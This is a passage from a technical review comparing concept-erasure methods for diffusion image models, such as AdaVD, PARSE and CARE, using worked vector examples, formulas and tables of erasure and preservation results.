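The differences were larger for objects. Accuracy on the nine classes other than the target fell by 6.7 points with UCE and 2.4 with double projections. If the condition held exactly, the second figure should be close to zero. Zhang and colleagues attribute the gap to the text encoder, which adds information about a token's position and mixes in other words before the embedding reaches cross-attention. The edit protects the embedding "Monet" had in the list, but "Monet" at the end of a long prompt about a harbour has a somewhat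 different embedding, so even listed painters are only partly protected in most real prompts.

### Double projections on FLUX

FLUX has no separate cross-attention layers, so Zhang and colleagues applied both methods to the embedding layer of its text encoders. At that layer, a token's vector does not yet depend on its position or neighbours, and the condition can hold exactly. They tested the same ten objects but no styles.

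| | Unedited | UCE | Double projections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target still recognised, average | 90.6% | 23.9% | 1.3% |
| Church still recognised | 99% | 63% | 12% |
| Golf ball still recognised | 100% | 76% | 1% |
| Accuracy lost on the other nine classes | – | 2.2 points | 0.6 points |

FID between images of retained classes made before and after the edit was 8.73 for double projections and 14.08 for UCE, although UCE did better when the target was a tench. In one case, the church, the first projection improved both erasure and preservation. When Zhang and colleagues used the span of "tower" and "factory" as the substitute instead of "factory" alone, the share of images with a recognisable church fell from 12% to 3%, and the loss on other classes fell from 0.3 points to 0.1.

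They also erased "cassette player" and measured accuracy on seven further classes, such as airliners and elephants. Average accuracy fell by 4.4 points with UCE and 0.4 with double projections. They present the test as going beyond the retained list, which would make it good evidence about unlisted concepts, but they also say the list contains one of the seven classes, the loudspeaker.

### Orthogonal concept erasure: rotating the weights

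Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Orthogonal Concept Erasure for Diffusion Models*, object to adding anything to the weights, because an additive update simultaneously changes the lengths and directions of a matrix's columns and the angles between them. In a small experiment with images of a cat, they found that halving all the weights had almost no effect, rotating all the columns together changed what the model drew, and rotating each column separately ruined the image. They conclude that the columns' directions carry a concept's meaning and that the angles between them maintain image quality.

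Their method therefore multiplies the old matrix by an orthogonal matrix $P$, a rotation that may include a reflection. The simplest form minimises UCE's two sums with $W = PW_{\text{old}}$, a classical problem with an exact solution. If the columns of $A$ are the target and retained concepts multiplied by $W_{\text{old}}$, and the columns of $B$ are the desired outputs, the solution is $P = UV^\top$, where $U\Sigma V^\top$ is the singular value decomposition of $BA^\top$. Exact matches for many targets can conflict, so in the final method Sun and colleagues replace the first sum with a condition on whole subspaces, which discourages the targets from pointing in directions perpendicular to all the substitutes.

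A rotation keeps the length of every output and the angle between any two. An unlisted concept therefore cannot shrink to half its length or merge with "art", as it did under UCE. But the fixed angle also prevents the target from merging with "art" if "art" stays where it is. In the two-dimensional example, the best rotation turns the whole plane by 26.6°, half the angle between Van Gogh and "art". This moves the target only halfway to "art" and turns the retained and unlisted concepts by the same angle.

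A real layer has many more dimensions, so a rotation can turn some directions and leave others unchanged, but the tension remains. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that their images may fall between the target and the substitute, and they attribute this to the condition on subspaces.

Of the three methods, theirs makes the most direct attempt to protect concepts that nobody listed. They average $cc^\top$ over all tokens in the COCO-30k captions and add this average to the retention term. The protection is soft, and it is strongest for concepts that appear often in captions of everyday photographs. When they erased 100 celebrities, adding this average improved FID on such captions from 22.76 to 18.33, but accuracy on the celebrities they wanted to keep only rose from 94.3% to 94.4%. Painters' names are probably as rare in these captions as celebrities' names.

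| Style erased | CLIP score for the style: UCE | Orthogonal erasure | FID on COCO captions: UCE | Orthogonal erasure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Van Gogh | 21.22 | 21.08 | 14.53 | 7.15 |
| Picasso | 22.84 | 20.92 | 7.65 | 8.57 |
| Monet | 23.17 | 21.35 | 14.44 | 7.30 |

FID here compares images from before and after the edit. Orthogonal erasure removed slightly more of each style and roughly halved the change to ordinary images for two of the three painters. But the captions in this test come from the same collection as the protected tokens, so the test favours the method. TIME's results also showed that images from everyday captions can look fine even when the edit damages concepts close to the target. For other painters, Sun and colleagues give only example images from FLUX, in which Monet's and Picasso's styles remain after Van Gogh's is removed.

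### SPACE: setting most weights to zero

Novello and Tonello started from a different problem, which is that UCE hardly works on SDXL. They suggest that in such large matrices UCE spreads a tiny change over a great many weights. Their method, SPACE, adds a penalty on the absolute size of every weight to UCE's objective:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{UCE}}(W) + \lambda \sum_{i,j} |w_{ij}|$$

This no longer has a one-step solution, so SPACE repeats a simple update up to 1,000 times, which takes less than two minutes. Each update lowers UCE's loss, then moves every weight a fixed amount towards zero and sets the smallest weights to exactly zero. At the end, 80 to 90% of the cross-attention weights are zero, and the edited matrices take up about 70% less storage.

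The resulting matrix is sparse, but the change from the original is not, because most of the original weights are now zero. The penalty would remove small weights even if there were no target to erase. It does not distinguish weights that matter for Van Gogh's style from those that matter for Picasso's, and UCE's list of retained concepts is still the only part of the objective that specifies which artists to protect. The table shows CLIP scores on SDXL after removing Van Gogh's style, with the share of images that CLIP assigned to the correct style in brackets.

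| | Unedited | UCE | SPACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Van Gogh (target) | 33.81 (100%) | 33.56 (86%) | 30.00 (72%) |
| Monet | 33.67 (100%) | 33.60 (94%) | 31.88 (88%) |
| Picasso | 34.06 (100%) | 33.68 (98%) | 27.85 (58%) |
| Warhol | 35.53 (98%) | 35.52 (96%) | 30.99 (74%) |
| Watercolour | 36.20 (100%) | 35.94 (98%) | 33.93 (92%) |
| Hokusai | 32.49 (100%) | 32.45 (100%) | 31.70 (100%) |

SPACE weakens Van Gogh's style far more than UCE does, but it weakens Picasso's and Warhol's even more. Picasso's drops by 6.2 points, compared with 3.8 for Van Gogh's. Novello and Tonello describe this as the best balance between erasure and preservation among the methods they tested, which is hard to accept for this edit. The result is also unstable, since Picasso's accuracy was 92% when they erased Van Gogh and Monet together, much higher than when they erased Van Gogh alone.

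When they ran the same number of iterations without the penalty, Van Gogh's style survived. They take this as evidence that sparsity makes the erasure effective. Given what happened to Picasso and Warhol, some of the erasure may come from losing weights that SDXL uses to imitate painters more generally, although Hokusai's style remained almost intact.

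## Removing a concept from the cross-attention values: AdaVD

UCE and its successors rewrite matrices that every prompt passes through, so an edit aimed at one painter also changes concepts that nobody listed. AdaVD (Adaptive Value Decomposer) changes value vectors while the model generates an image, without changing the matrices, and it can edit the vector for "gogh" without affecting the one for "Monet". Wang and colleagues (not the team behind concept algebra) presented it in 2025 at CVPR, a computer-vision conference. They edit only the values because they treat them as the "what" pathway.

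### The edit in one layer

To erase Van Gogh, AdaVD first encodes his name separately from the user's prompt. It copies the embedding of the last subject token, "gogh", into every position except the start marker's. This ensures that AdaVD can match the name wherever it appears in the prompt, because it later compares the prompt with the target position by position. Each cross-attention layer multiplies the copied embedding by its own value matrix $W_V$ to produce that layer's target value vector $t$.

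Every token in the user's prompt also has a value vector $v$ in each layer. AdaVD subtracts the component of $v$ along the target and keeps the rest:

$$v' = v - \frac{\langle t, v\rangle}{\langle t, t\rangle}\,t$$

The start marker keeps its original value vector. The text encoder's causal mask makes the marker's embedding the same for every prompt, so it contains nothing about Van Gogh.

In the two-dimensional example from the first section, $t$ is Van Gogh's vector, $(3, 4)$. A token whose value vector is also $(3, 4)$ becomes $(0, 0)$, so "gogh" still receives its share of the attention but contributes nothing. Monet's vector, $(5, 0)$, becomes

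$$(5, 0) - \frac{15}{25}\,(3, 4) = (3.2, -2.4)$$

Monet's value on the painterly-structure axis falls by 1.8, from 5 to 3.2. His value on the axis for Van Gogh's own traits falls from 0 to −2.4. The target vector has components on both axes, so subtracting any of it changes both values.

### Several targets at once

With two or more targets, subtracting each target's component separately would remove their shared part twice. Suppose an editor wants to erase both Monet and Van Gogh. Monet's vector has a component of $(1.8, 2.4)$ along Van Gogh's vector and $(5, 0)$ along itself. Subtracting both components from Monet's vector leaves $(-1.8, -2.4)$ instead of zero.

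AdaVD avoids this with Gram–Schmidt orthogonalisation, a standard procedure that replaces the targets with perpendicular directions of length 1 spanning the same subspace. It scales Van Gogh's vector to $o_1 = (0.6, 0.8)$. It then removes Monet's component along $o_1$, which leaves $(3.2, -2.4)$, and scales the result to $o_2 = (0.8, -0.6)$. The edit for $n$ targets is

$$v' = v - \sum_{h=1}^{n} \langle o_h, v\rangle\, o_h$$

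and Monet's vector becomes exactly $(0, 0)$.

If value vectors had only two dimensions, erasing two painters would leave no dimensions for any other painter. Real value vectors have hundreds, so a few dozen targets take up a small part of the space. Wang and colleagues erased up to 40 concepts at once, including characters, celebrities and artists. Their evidence is a set of example images, in which retained concepts looked almost the same as before erasure, though small changes built up, for example in Pooh Bear's hands and mouth.

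### The token-masking test

The tokens in a prompt do not all contribute equally to the picture. Wang and colleagues generated images from the same prompt with all the value vectors intact, with the end markers' values set to zero, and with all the other values set to zero instead. They found that the words carried more of the distinctive content than the end markers did, and concluded that the strength of the edit should vary from token to token.

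The test is rough because the "content" tokens include the start marker. The result also may not hold for every kind of concept. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) repeated the test with different concepts in *Uni-AdaVD*, an extension of the method by an overlapping team. In Stable Diffusion 1.4, masking the content tokens removed Snoopy, but masking the end markers worked better against nudity. In FLUX, which uses the T5 encoder, neither masking removed the target reliably.

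Zhou and colleagues therefore build the target vector differently for each case. For a named character in a CLIP-based model, they still copy the last subject token. For nudity, they average the embeddings from that token to the end marker, and for T5, they average all the target's words. On prompts that tend to elicit nudity, a detector found 406 exposed body parts in the original model's images, 95 after AdaVD and 26 after the new version. FID on ordinary captions rose from 11.10 to 17.23, so the stronger erasure also changed other images more. The new version also has a different gate, so the improvement does not come from the target vector alone.

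An artist's style may behave more like nudity than like Snoopy, since the style in Yu and colleagues' example images, described earlier, came from the end markers. If that is typical, a target vector built from "gogh" alone could miss part of what makes a picture look like a Van Gogh.

### The gate

Plain projection can remove too much from prompts that are only loosely related to the target. Wang and colleagues therefore multiply the subtraction by a factor $\delta$, which depends on the cosine similarity between the two value vectors:

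$$v' = v - \delta\,\frac{\langle t, v\rangle}{\langle t, t\rangle}\,t, \qquad \delta = \frac{s}{1 + e^{-p\,(\cos(t,\,v) - \epsilon)}}$$

This is a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to $s$. It reaches half its maximum when the similarity equals the threshold $\epsilon$, and $p$ sets how steeply it rises. With several targets, the perpendicular directions no longer correspond to individual concepts, so AdaVD rewrites the total subtraction as a weighted sum of the original target vectors and gives each target its own $\delta$.

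For example, with $s = 1$, $p = 10$ and $\epsilon = 0.5$, the cosine of 0.6 between Van Gogh and Monet gives $\delta = 1/(1 + e^{-1}) = 0.73$, and Monet's vector becomes about $(3.68, -1.75)$ instead of $(3.2, -2.4)$. The damage is smaller but of the same kind, because the gate scales the whole subtraction by one number and cannot keep the painterly structure on the first axis while removing the traits on the second. Upman and colleagues trace much of the collateral damage in this family of methods to such shared structure, and the next section describes how they correct the direction.

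Wang and colleagues used far more extreme settings for characters, styles and celebrities, with $s = 2$, $p = 100$ and $\epsilon = 0.93$.

| Cosine with the target | δ |
|---|---|
| 0.65 | about 0.000000000001 |
| 0.90 | 0.09 |
| 0.93 | 1.00 |
| 0.96 | 1.91 |
| 1.00 | 2.00 |

With these settings, the gate is nearly an on/off switch. Mickey Mouse has a cosine similarity of 0.65 with Snoopy, which Wang and colleagues call relatively large, yet the gate leaves a vector at that similarity unchanged. It would also leave Monet's $(5, 0)$ unchanged.

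At the other end, when $\delta$ is 2, the method subtracts the target component twice instead of projecting it out. This reverses the component, so $(3, 4)$ becomes $(-3, -4)$, and the word "gogh" pushes the image away from Van Gogh instead of contributing nothing. Upman and colleagues prove that, for $\delta$ between 0 and 1, the gated subtraction is the smallest change to a vector that reduces its target component by that fraction. The settings actually used have $\delta$ above 1, so they do more than remove the component.

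### Results on Stable Diffusion 1.4

Wang and colleagues tested each artist with 30 prompt templates and ten images per template, using the same random seed before and after the edit. The table gives the results of erasing Van Gogh, with FID measured between the images generated before and after the edit. Of the compared methods, Concept Ablation fine-tunes the model to replace the target with something generic, SPM trains a small adapter for each concept, and SLD alters the guidance. SAFREE uses orthogonal projection, as AdaVD does, but applies it to the text embeddings.

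| | CLIP score, Van Gogh | FID, Monet | FID, Picasso | FID, Caravaggio | FID, Warhol |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 29.21 | – | – | – | – |
| Concept Ablation | 28.80 | 138.72 | 71.71 | 73.10 | 70.30 |
| MACE | 27.74 | 69.79 | 65.77 | 75.41 | 83.37 |
| SPM | 24.78 | 32.27 | 62.25 | 61.50 | 58.30 |
| SLD | 27.48 | 109.11 | 103.96 | 119.32 | 103.89 |
| SAFREE | 25.82 | 128.71 | 130.35 | 134.46 | 127.72 |
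| AdaVD | 24.87 | 2.66 | 6.82 | 6.84 | 8.36 |

AdaVD and SPM reduce Van Gogh's score by almost the same amount, but AdaVD's FIDs for the other painters are 7 to 12 times lower. AdaVD's erasure was weaker for the other two artists, lowering Picasso's score from 29.06 to 26.99 and Monet's from 29.02 to 26.30. Negative prompting lowered them further, to 26.14 and 24.47, but did much more damage to other painters.

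Results for characters were similar. Erasing Snoopy lowered his score from 28.51 to 20.28, the best result of any method compared. FID was 5.72 for Mickey (33.06 with SPM), 8.56 for SpongeBob (34.70) and 2.32 for dogs (19.61). According to the paper's text, AdaVD's FID is 33% below the runner-up's, but the reductions in its table are 67 to 88%. When Wang and colleagues erased Snoopy, Mickey and SpongeBob together, all three scores fell to about 20, and FID for dogs rose only to 2.79. Among celebrities, the largest side effect was an FID of 13.11 for Tom Cruise after they erased Bruce Lee.

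The gate accounts for much of this preservation. Bae and colleagues found that the cross-attention channels for Van Gogh and Monet overlap, and Monet's FID of 2.66 is compatible with that finding. It probably means that few value vectors in Monet prompts come close to a cosine of 0.93 with "gogh", so the method rarely edits them. The two painters' value vectors could still be quite similar below that threshold. Wang and colleagues show images for lower thresholds, in which Mickey changes more as $\epsilon$ falls. With $s = 2$ and $\epsilon = 0.6$, they judge the erasure of Snoopy excessive.

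A narrow gate also misses things. AdaVD struggled to erase Van Gogh's style from a prompt that calls "The Starry Night" a masterpiece in his style. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the words "Starry Night", which are strongly associated with the painter. Adding "Starry Night" as a second target helped, and so did doubling $s$. If they kept the other settings, the second remedy cannot have worked by reaching many more tokens, since a token with a cosine of 0.8 still has a $\delta$ close to zero. It must have worked mainly by pushing harder on the tokens already above the threshold, where a vector equal to the target now becomes −3 times itself. (The section on CASE covers AdaVD's results on more varied prompts.)

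### Run time

Wang and colleagues timed how long each method took to erase ten concepts and then generate ten images on one NVIDIA A40 graphics card. AdaVD took 22 seconds, SLD 14 seconds, MACE about 9 minutes, Concept Ablation nearly 3 hours and SPM about 20 hours. AdaVD needs only 4 seconds of preparation because it requires no training.

However, AdaVD has to repeat the subtraction for every image, and it takes 1.8 seconds per image compared with 0.9 for MACE. After about 590 images, MACE's total time is lower. AdaVD therefore suits a service whose list of forbidden concepts changes often. As with concept algebra, anyone who has a copy of the model can skip the edit.

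### Pictures of the erased component, and roses without red

Wang and colleagues visualised the difference $v - v'$ to examine what the method removes. The pictures resembled the target when the prompt named it, as with Mickey, Van Gogh or Bruce Lee, and showed no recognisable pattern for other prompts. Wang and colleagues take this as evidence that the erased components carry no meaningful content for retained concepts.

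The gate would produce this result even if the target vector contained much structure shared with other concepts. When a retained concept falls below the threshold, $\delta$ is almost zero, and so is the difference between $v$ and $v'$. When the prompt names Van Gogh, the difference is a multiple of $t$, which includes any brushwork he shares with Monet as well as his own traits. We can't separate the shared brushwork from his own traits just by seeing that the picture looks like a Van Gogh. Visualising the component along $t$ for a Monet prompt with the gate switched off would have been more informative.

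Wang and colleagues also used AdaVD to remove "red" from apples and roses, an association like the one between beds and pillows. In their examples, the fruit and flowers remain but are no longer red. They also removed rain and fog from scenes whose prompts mentioned neither. These edits require the method to subtract something from words other than the target, and "rose" would need a value vector very similar to that of "red" to pass a threshold of 0.93. They give that threshold only for characters, styles and celebrities, so these examples may depend on a lower one. A lower threshold would also subject more of the concepts meant to be kept to the edit, and they report no FID for this test.

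### From one layer to the whole network

The algebra guarantees that no token's edited value has a component along $t$, but only within one layer and only when $\delta = 1$. It doesn't guarantee that the finished image contains no trace of Van Gogh. Each of Stable Diffusion's 16 cross-attention layers has its own target direction, and the model runs all of them at every denoising step. A change in one layer alters the image features, and so the queries and attention weights in later layers. Components at right angles to $t$ can also add up to something recognisable. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they have no rigorous theory of how the edits accumulate across layers, and leave it to future work.

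Zhou and colleagues provide some measurements. In FLUX they erased Snoopy by editing the text's keys, its values, or both.

| Edited vectors | CLIP score, Snoopy | FID, dog | FID, cat |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.08 | – | – |
| Keys only | 27.14 | 23.48 | 26.69 |
| Values only | 20.10 | 9.25 | 16.43 |
| Keys and values | 19.95 | 78.22 | 88.35 |

Editing the keys as well as the values barely improved erasure and did far more damage to images of dogs and cats. This is good evidence for editing only the values, at least when the target concept is a character. Applying the edit to the value vectors of the image tokens instead of the text tokens ruined the images.

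They also found that one threshold does not suit every layer, because target and retained concepts are further apart in some layers than in others. They therefore set each layer's $\epsilon$ from the difference between the two groups' similarities. Replacing a fixed threshold of 0.5 with these values lowered Snoopy's score from 24.99 to 20.10 and the FID for dogs from 34.56 to 9.25. A fixed 0.5 is a weak baseline, given that the original method used 0.93 in Stable Diffusion. Still, the new thresholds improved both erasure and preservation, which simply making the edit stronger or weaker seldom does. Setting them requires examples of concepts to keep, which the original AdaVD did not need.

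Style was harder to separate in FLUX. AdaVD lowered the CLIP score for Van Gogh from 24.51 to 21.64, the best result in the comparison, but FID for the four retained styles (pencil sketch, stained glass, pixel art and Gothic) ranged from 25.15 to 33.10. Concept Ablation did slightly better on two of the four, though it removed much less of Van Gogh's style. The test did not check whether other painters' styles were preserved.

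### Widening the single direction

A single direction per layer describes the concept "Van Gogh" only narrowly. *To Erase, or Not to Erase* (Saha, Anguluri and Gaur, 2026) instead uses a subspace of several directions. Its method, PARSE, first appeared in July 2026 and has three stages.

The first stage searches the text encoder's vocabulary for words that can bring the target back. For every word, PARSE runs the network on a prompt such as "a photo of [word]" and on an empty prompt, and records how the noise predictions differ. It ranks the words by how closely this difference matches the target's. It then checks images generated from the top candidates and keeps only words whose images consistently contain the target. When the target is "apple", for example, this check drops "fruit", because many pictures of fruit contain no apples. The words that pass form the erase bank, and the rest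 of the vocabulary forms the retain bank.

The second stage converts both banks into value vectors. If the columns of $R$ are perpendicular directions of length 1 for the retained concepts, PARSE removes from every erase direction whatever lies in their span, makes the remainders perpendicular to one another, and collects them as the columns of $E$. The edit is

$$v' = (I - EE^\top)\,v$$

In the two-dimensional example, with Monet as the only retained concept, removing the part of Van Gogh's $(3, 4)$ that it shares with Monet leaves the direction $(0, 1)$. Projecting out this direction keeps Monet's vector at $(5, 0)$ and changes Van Gogh's to $(3, 0)$. The same projection applies to every prompt because there is no gate. Protection of other concepts therefore depends on the retain bank rather than on low similarity to the target.

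Saha and colleagues report a retain bank of about 40,000 words on average, but the embeddings in Stable Diffusion 1.4 have only 768 dimensions. That many words would normally span the whole space, so removing their span would leave nothing to erase. A working version has to summarise the words with far fewer directions, so the guarantee covers only those directions.

In the third stage, PARSE looks for anything the first two missed. It uses textual inversion, which learns a new embedding from example images, to find an input that makes the edited model generate the target again. It converts this embedding into a value vector and removes the parts already covered by $R$ and $E$. If the remainder is more than 0.6 times as long as the value vector, PARSE adds it to $E$ as a new direction. It repeats this process up to five times.

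### What the extra directions gain

Saha and colleagues measured how often a classifier still detected Van Gogh's style after the edit. They tested direct prompts and two attacks, UnlearnDiff (which searches for prompts) and the stronger CCE (which searches for an embedding). They computed FID on images generated from everyday COCO captions and compared it with the unedited model's score.

| | Direct prompts | UnlearnDiff | CCE | FID |
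|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 75.97% | 83.00% | 65.50% | 14.23 |
| UCE | 65.02% | 89.88% | 76.60% | 14.56 |
| AdaVD | 5.00% | 48.09% | 74.80% | 14.40 |
| STEREO | 0.00% | 0.00% | 16.89% | 16.25 |
| PARSE | 0.00% | 0.00% | 6.02% | 14.30 |

AdaVD blocks nearly all direct requests for Van Gogh's style but almost none of the attacks that search for an embedding that reproduces it. This is expected because AdaVD removes a single direction, using a narrow gate, so an attacker only has to find an embedding that produces the style from a different direction. PARSE blocks most of these attacks, with little change to FID on ordinary captions.

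Most of the gain comes from finding more directions. CCE's success rate is 6% with all three stages, 40% without the vocabulary search, and 10% without the search for new embeddings. Leaving out the protection of retained concepts raises the success rate only to 7.5% and FID from 14.30 to 14.40.

The benefit to other painters is less certain. In a test that erased five artists, the CLIP score for retained artists was 30.91 with PARSE and 30.60 with AdaVD. LPIPS, which measures how different two images look and is 0 for identical ones, was 0.38 with PARSE and 0.42 with AdaVD. These improvements are small, given that PARSE explicitly protects retained concepts. AdaVD's high LPIPS is hard to reconcile with the nearly unchanged images in Wang and colleagues' test, although the two tests used different artists and erased different numbers of them.

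The supplement has a separate table for erasing Monet, but its figures for direct prompts and CCE are identical to those for Van Gogh, to two decimal places, for the unedited model and all eight baselines in the main comparison. The tables for a parachute and a garbage truck match in the same way. Separate experiments are very unlikely to produce such matches, so these extra targets add little independent evidence that PARSE outperforms the other methods.

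PARSE is also much slower than AdaVD. Indexing the vocabulary takes about 4.9 hours, once per model, and each erasure then takes 10.7 minutes on an H100, a much faster graphics card than the A40 used to test AdaVD. Saha and colleagues acknowledge that searching word by word limits the method for concepts that depend on several words or on context. For a painter, the index would have to capture the effect of "in the style of Van Gogh" using prompts such as "a photo of gogh", which describe a subject rather than a style.

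## Protecting related concepts with their covariance: CARE

CARE (Covariance-Aware Retained-subspace Erasure), which Upman and colleagues released in July 2026, protects retained concepts more softly than PARSE does. It keeps AdaVD's gate but replaces the raw target direction with one that gives less weight to the part shared with the retained concepts.

Upman and colleagues argue that a target's value vector also contains features the target shares with related concepts. A painter's vector includes colours and brushwork common to many painters, a cartoon character's includes shapes common to cartoons, and a celebrity's includes the general form of a face. Subtracting the whole vector removes these shared features along with the target. *Now You See It, Now You Don’t* (2025) had already identified the failure to model such overlap as the main reason earlier methods trade fidelity against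 robustness.

The pattern of damage fits this diagnosis. In *Erasing More Than Intended?* (2025), erasing "cat" with UCE reduced CLIP's accuracy on lynxes from 94% to 69% and on panthers from 84% to 68%, while accuracy on houses and hot air balloons stayed at 100%. With Receler, accuracy on lynxes fell to 12%, and houses were again unaffected. *Fantastic Targets for Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2025) also found that erasing one concept affects only a few others. However, "bell cote" and "oboe" changed no matter which concept the researchers erased, which closeness to the target cannot explain.

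### A direction that avoids the anchors

CARE needs a small bank of anchors, six by default, that represent concepts to keep. For each cross-attention layer and token position, it records the anchors' value vectors and stacks them as the rows of a matrix $B$. With $M$ anchors and a target vector $t$, the new direction is

$$d = \left(\frac{1}{M}B^\top B + \gamma I\right)^{-1} t$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix and $\gamma$ is a positive number that the editor chooses.

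The formula solves a simple problem. We want a direction whose dot product with the target is fixed, say at 1, but whose dot products with the anchors $b_1, \dots, b_M$ are as small as possible. We therefore minimise

$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} \langle b_m, d\rangle^2 + \gamma\|d\|^2 = d^\top\left(\frac{1}{M}B^\top B + \gamma I\right)d$$

subject to $\langle d, t\rangle = 1$. At the minimum, the derivative of this expression must be a multiple of $t$, so $d$ must be a multiple of the inverse matrix times $t$. The multiple doesn't matter, because the edit divides by the squared length of $d$:

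$$v' = v - \delta\,\frac{\langle d, v\rangle}{\langle d, d\rangle}\,d$$

Here $\delta$ is the gate, which still compares $v$ with the raw target $t$. Upman and colleagues relate the direction to Fisher's linear discriminant, a classical method for finding the direction that best separates two groups.

Unlike a covariance, the matrix $B^\top B/M$ keeps the anchors' average instead of subtracting it. If every anchor had the same brushwork component, subtracting the average would cancel that component, and the method would leave the brushwork unprotected.

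### What γ does

The anchors' vectors span a subspace with perpendicular directions $u_i$. Let $\lambda_i$ be the anchors' average squared component along $u_i$. The inverse matrix divides the target's component along $u_i$ by $\lambda_i + \gamma$ and everything outside the subspace by $\gamma$. Each shared component therefore shrinks to $\gamma/(\lambda_i + \gamma)$ of its original size relative to the unshared part.

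In the two-dimensional example, the target is Van Gogh, $(3, 4)$, and the only anchor is Monet, $(5, 0)$. Then $\lambda$ is 25 and

$$d = \left(\frac{3}{25 + \gamma},\; \frac{4}{\gamma}\right)$$

The table shows the results with $\delta = 1$. It rescales $d$ so that its second entry is always 4.

| γ | Direction | Monet becomes | Van Gogh becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approaching 0 | (0, 4) | (5, 0) | (3, 0) |
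| 1 | (0.12, 4) | (5.00, −0.14) | (2.88, −0.08) |
| 25 | (1.5, 4) | (4.38, −1.64) | (1.32, −0.49) |
| Growing without limit | (3, 4) | (3.2, −2.4) | (0, 0) |

When $\gamma$ is very large, the anchors hardly matter, $d$ becomes a multiple of $t$, and CARE reduces to AdaVD. When $\gamma$ is small, the Monet concept barely changes, but the part of the Van Gogh concept that overlaps with Monet also remains. If the first axis represents visible strokes that both artists use, the result should still look like a painting, but not like a Van Gogh.

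Whether $\gamma$ is small depends on its size relative to the squared components of the value vectors, so the same $\gamma$ protects the anchors more strongly in layers with longer value vectors. Upman and colleagues set $\gamma$ to 0.5 for characters and 0.2 for styles.

The calculation adds little work. A standard identity reduces the large matrix inverse to an $M \times M$ inverse, with $M = 6$ here. Preparation takes 1.2 seconds, and generating an image takes 0.7% longer than with AdaVD.

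### Why hard projection leaves the anchors unchanged

Let the columns of $R$ be perpendicular directions of length 1 that span the anchors' value vectors. As $\gamma$ approaches 0, the part of the target outside this span dominates $d$, provided there is such a part. The direction then becomes a multiple of

$$t^\perp = (I - RR^\top)\,t$$

Any vector $w$ in the span has the form $Ra$ for some list of coefficients $a$. Because $R^\top R = I$,

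$$\langle t^\perp, w\rangle = t^\top(I - RR^\top)Ra = t^\top(R - R)\,a = 0$$

The edit subtracts a multiple of this dot product, so $w$ doesn't change at all, whatever the value of $\delta$.

This guarantee has the same limits as that of double projections. CARE also uses a positive $\gamma$ in practice, so even the anchors can move slightly. Concepts outside the span may change more than they would under subtraction along the target's raw vector. With $\delta = 1$, hard projection moves an unlisted painter from $(0, 5)$ to $(0, 0)$, whereas subtracting along Van Gogh's raw vector would leave $(-2.4, 1.8)$. This happens because the new direction concentrates the edit on what distinguishes the target from the anchors, and an unlisted painter may share some of that.

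### Results for painters

Upman and colleagues tested CARE on Stable Diffusion 1.4 using the AdaVD paper's protocol. The column after the method gives the CLIP score for the erased painter, and the remaining columns give FID for the retained painters.

| Erased | Method | CLIP score | Van Gogh | Picasso | Monet | Warhol | Caravaggio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Van Gogh | AdaVD | 24.87 | – | 6.82 | 2.66 | 8.36 | 6.84 |
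| | CARE | 23.63 | – | 5.86 | 2.44 | 8.59 | 4.80 |
| Picasso | AdaVD | 26.99 | 5.49 | – | 2.33 | 9.38 | 7.05 |
| | CARE | 26.99 | 5.18 | – | 1.69 | 7.53 | 4.36 |
| Monet | AdaVD | 26.30 | 6.94 | 6.50 | – | 8.46 | 7.19 |
| | CARE | 24.58 | 5.85 | 5.46 | – | 7.21 | 4.22 |

CARE has a lower FID than AdaVD in 11 of 12 comparisons, all except Warhol after Van Gogh is erased. The FID for Caravaggio improves most, by 30 to 41%. CARE erases Van Gogh and Monet more strongly than AdaVD does, and it erases Picasso equally well, though neither method weakens Picasso's style much. CARE could not have improved preservation dramatically, because AdaVD's gate already leaves most retained concepts nearly unchanged and CARE's new direction affects only tokens that pass the gate.

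However, Upman and colleagues ran only CARE themselves and copied the baseline scores, including AdaVD's, from Wang and colleagues' paper. Scores can change a lot with the set-up. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SPEED*, used as many style prompts and images as the AdaVD paper, but 20 denoising steps instead of 30. After erasing Van Gogh with Concept Ablation, they measured an FID of 63.80 for Monet, compared with 138.72 in the AdaVD paper. Differences of one or two points between CARE and a copied baseline are therefore weak evidence.

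### A fairer comparison, and a cliff

Upman and colleagues reran AdaVD for two celebrities, with fewer prompts and one random seed. They erased Bruce Lee and measured the effect on Tom Cruise, then erased Melania Trump and measured the effect on Anne Hathaway.

| γ | CLIP score, Lee | FID, Cruise | CLIP score, Trump | FID, Hathaway |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limit (AdaVD) | 18.95 | 11.72 | 22.33 | 6.93 |
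| 1.00 | 17.65 | 10.06 | 20.99 | 5.33 |
| 0.50 | 17.27 | 7.56 | 21.17 | 5.64 |
| 0.20 | 17.19 | 6.53 | 21.59 | 5.09 |
| 0.10 | 30.01 | 4.42 | 29.39 | 4.35 |
| 0.05 | 29.99 | 4.09 | 29.46 | 4.21 |

From the top row to $\gamma = 0.2$, Cruise's FID falls by 44% while Lee's erasure becomes slightly stronger. Only the direction changes between these rows, so this is the best evidence that shared structure causes some of the damage. The rerun also shows that the small differences are unreliable. With the copied baseline, CARE appeared to change Hathaway slightly more than AdaVD did (6.85 against 6.52), but in the rerun it changes her less.

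CARE erases Lee more thoroughly, which is surprising because it removes less of the target's own vector. The two-dimensional example suggests a possible reason. A token at $(2, 5)$ has a cosine of 0.97 with Van Gogh but mixes the two axes in different proportions. With $\delta = 1$, subtracting along $t$ leaves $(-1.12, 0.84)$, which still contains some of Van Gogh's own traits, while hard projection leaves $(2, 0)$, which contains none.

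When $\gamma$ is below 0.2, erasure nearly stops. Lee's score of about 30 is close to the 30.77 that Upman and colleagues give for the unedited model. They explain that a very small $\gamma$ protects the retained subspace too much. In the example, Van Gogh keeps $(3, 0)$, and so much of a celebrity's vector may lie in the span of other people's vectors that the part left after erasure is enough to draw the face.

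That explains why erasure weakens but not why it collapses suddenly. Halving $\gamma$ reduces the relative weight of any shared component by at most half, yet going from 0.2 to 0.1 undoes almost all of the erasure. Upman and colleagues describe $\gamma$ as a continuous control over the trade-off. That is roughly true for preservation, but erasure seems to change abruptly over a narrow range of $\gamma$, which an editor would have to find by trial and error.

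### Mickey and SpongeBob

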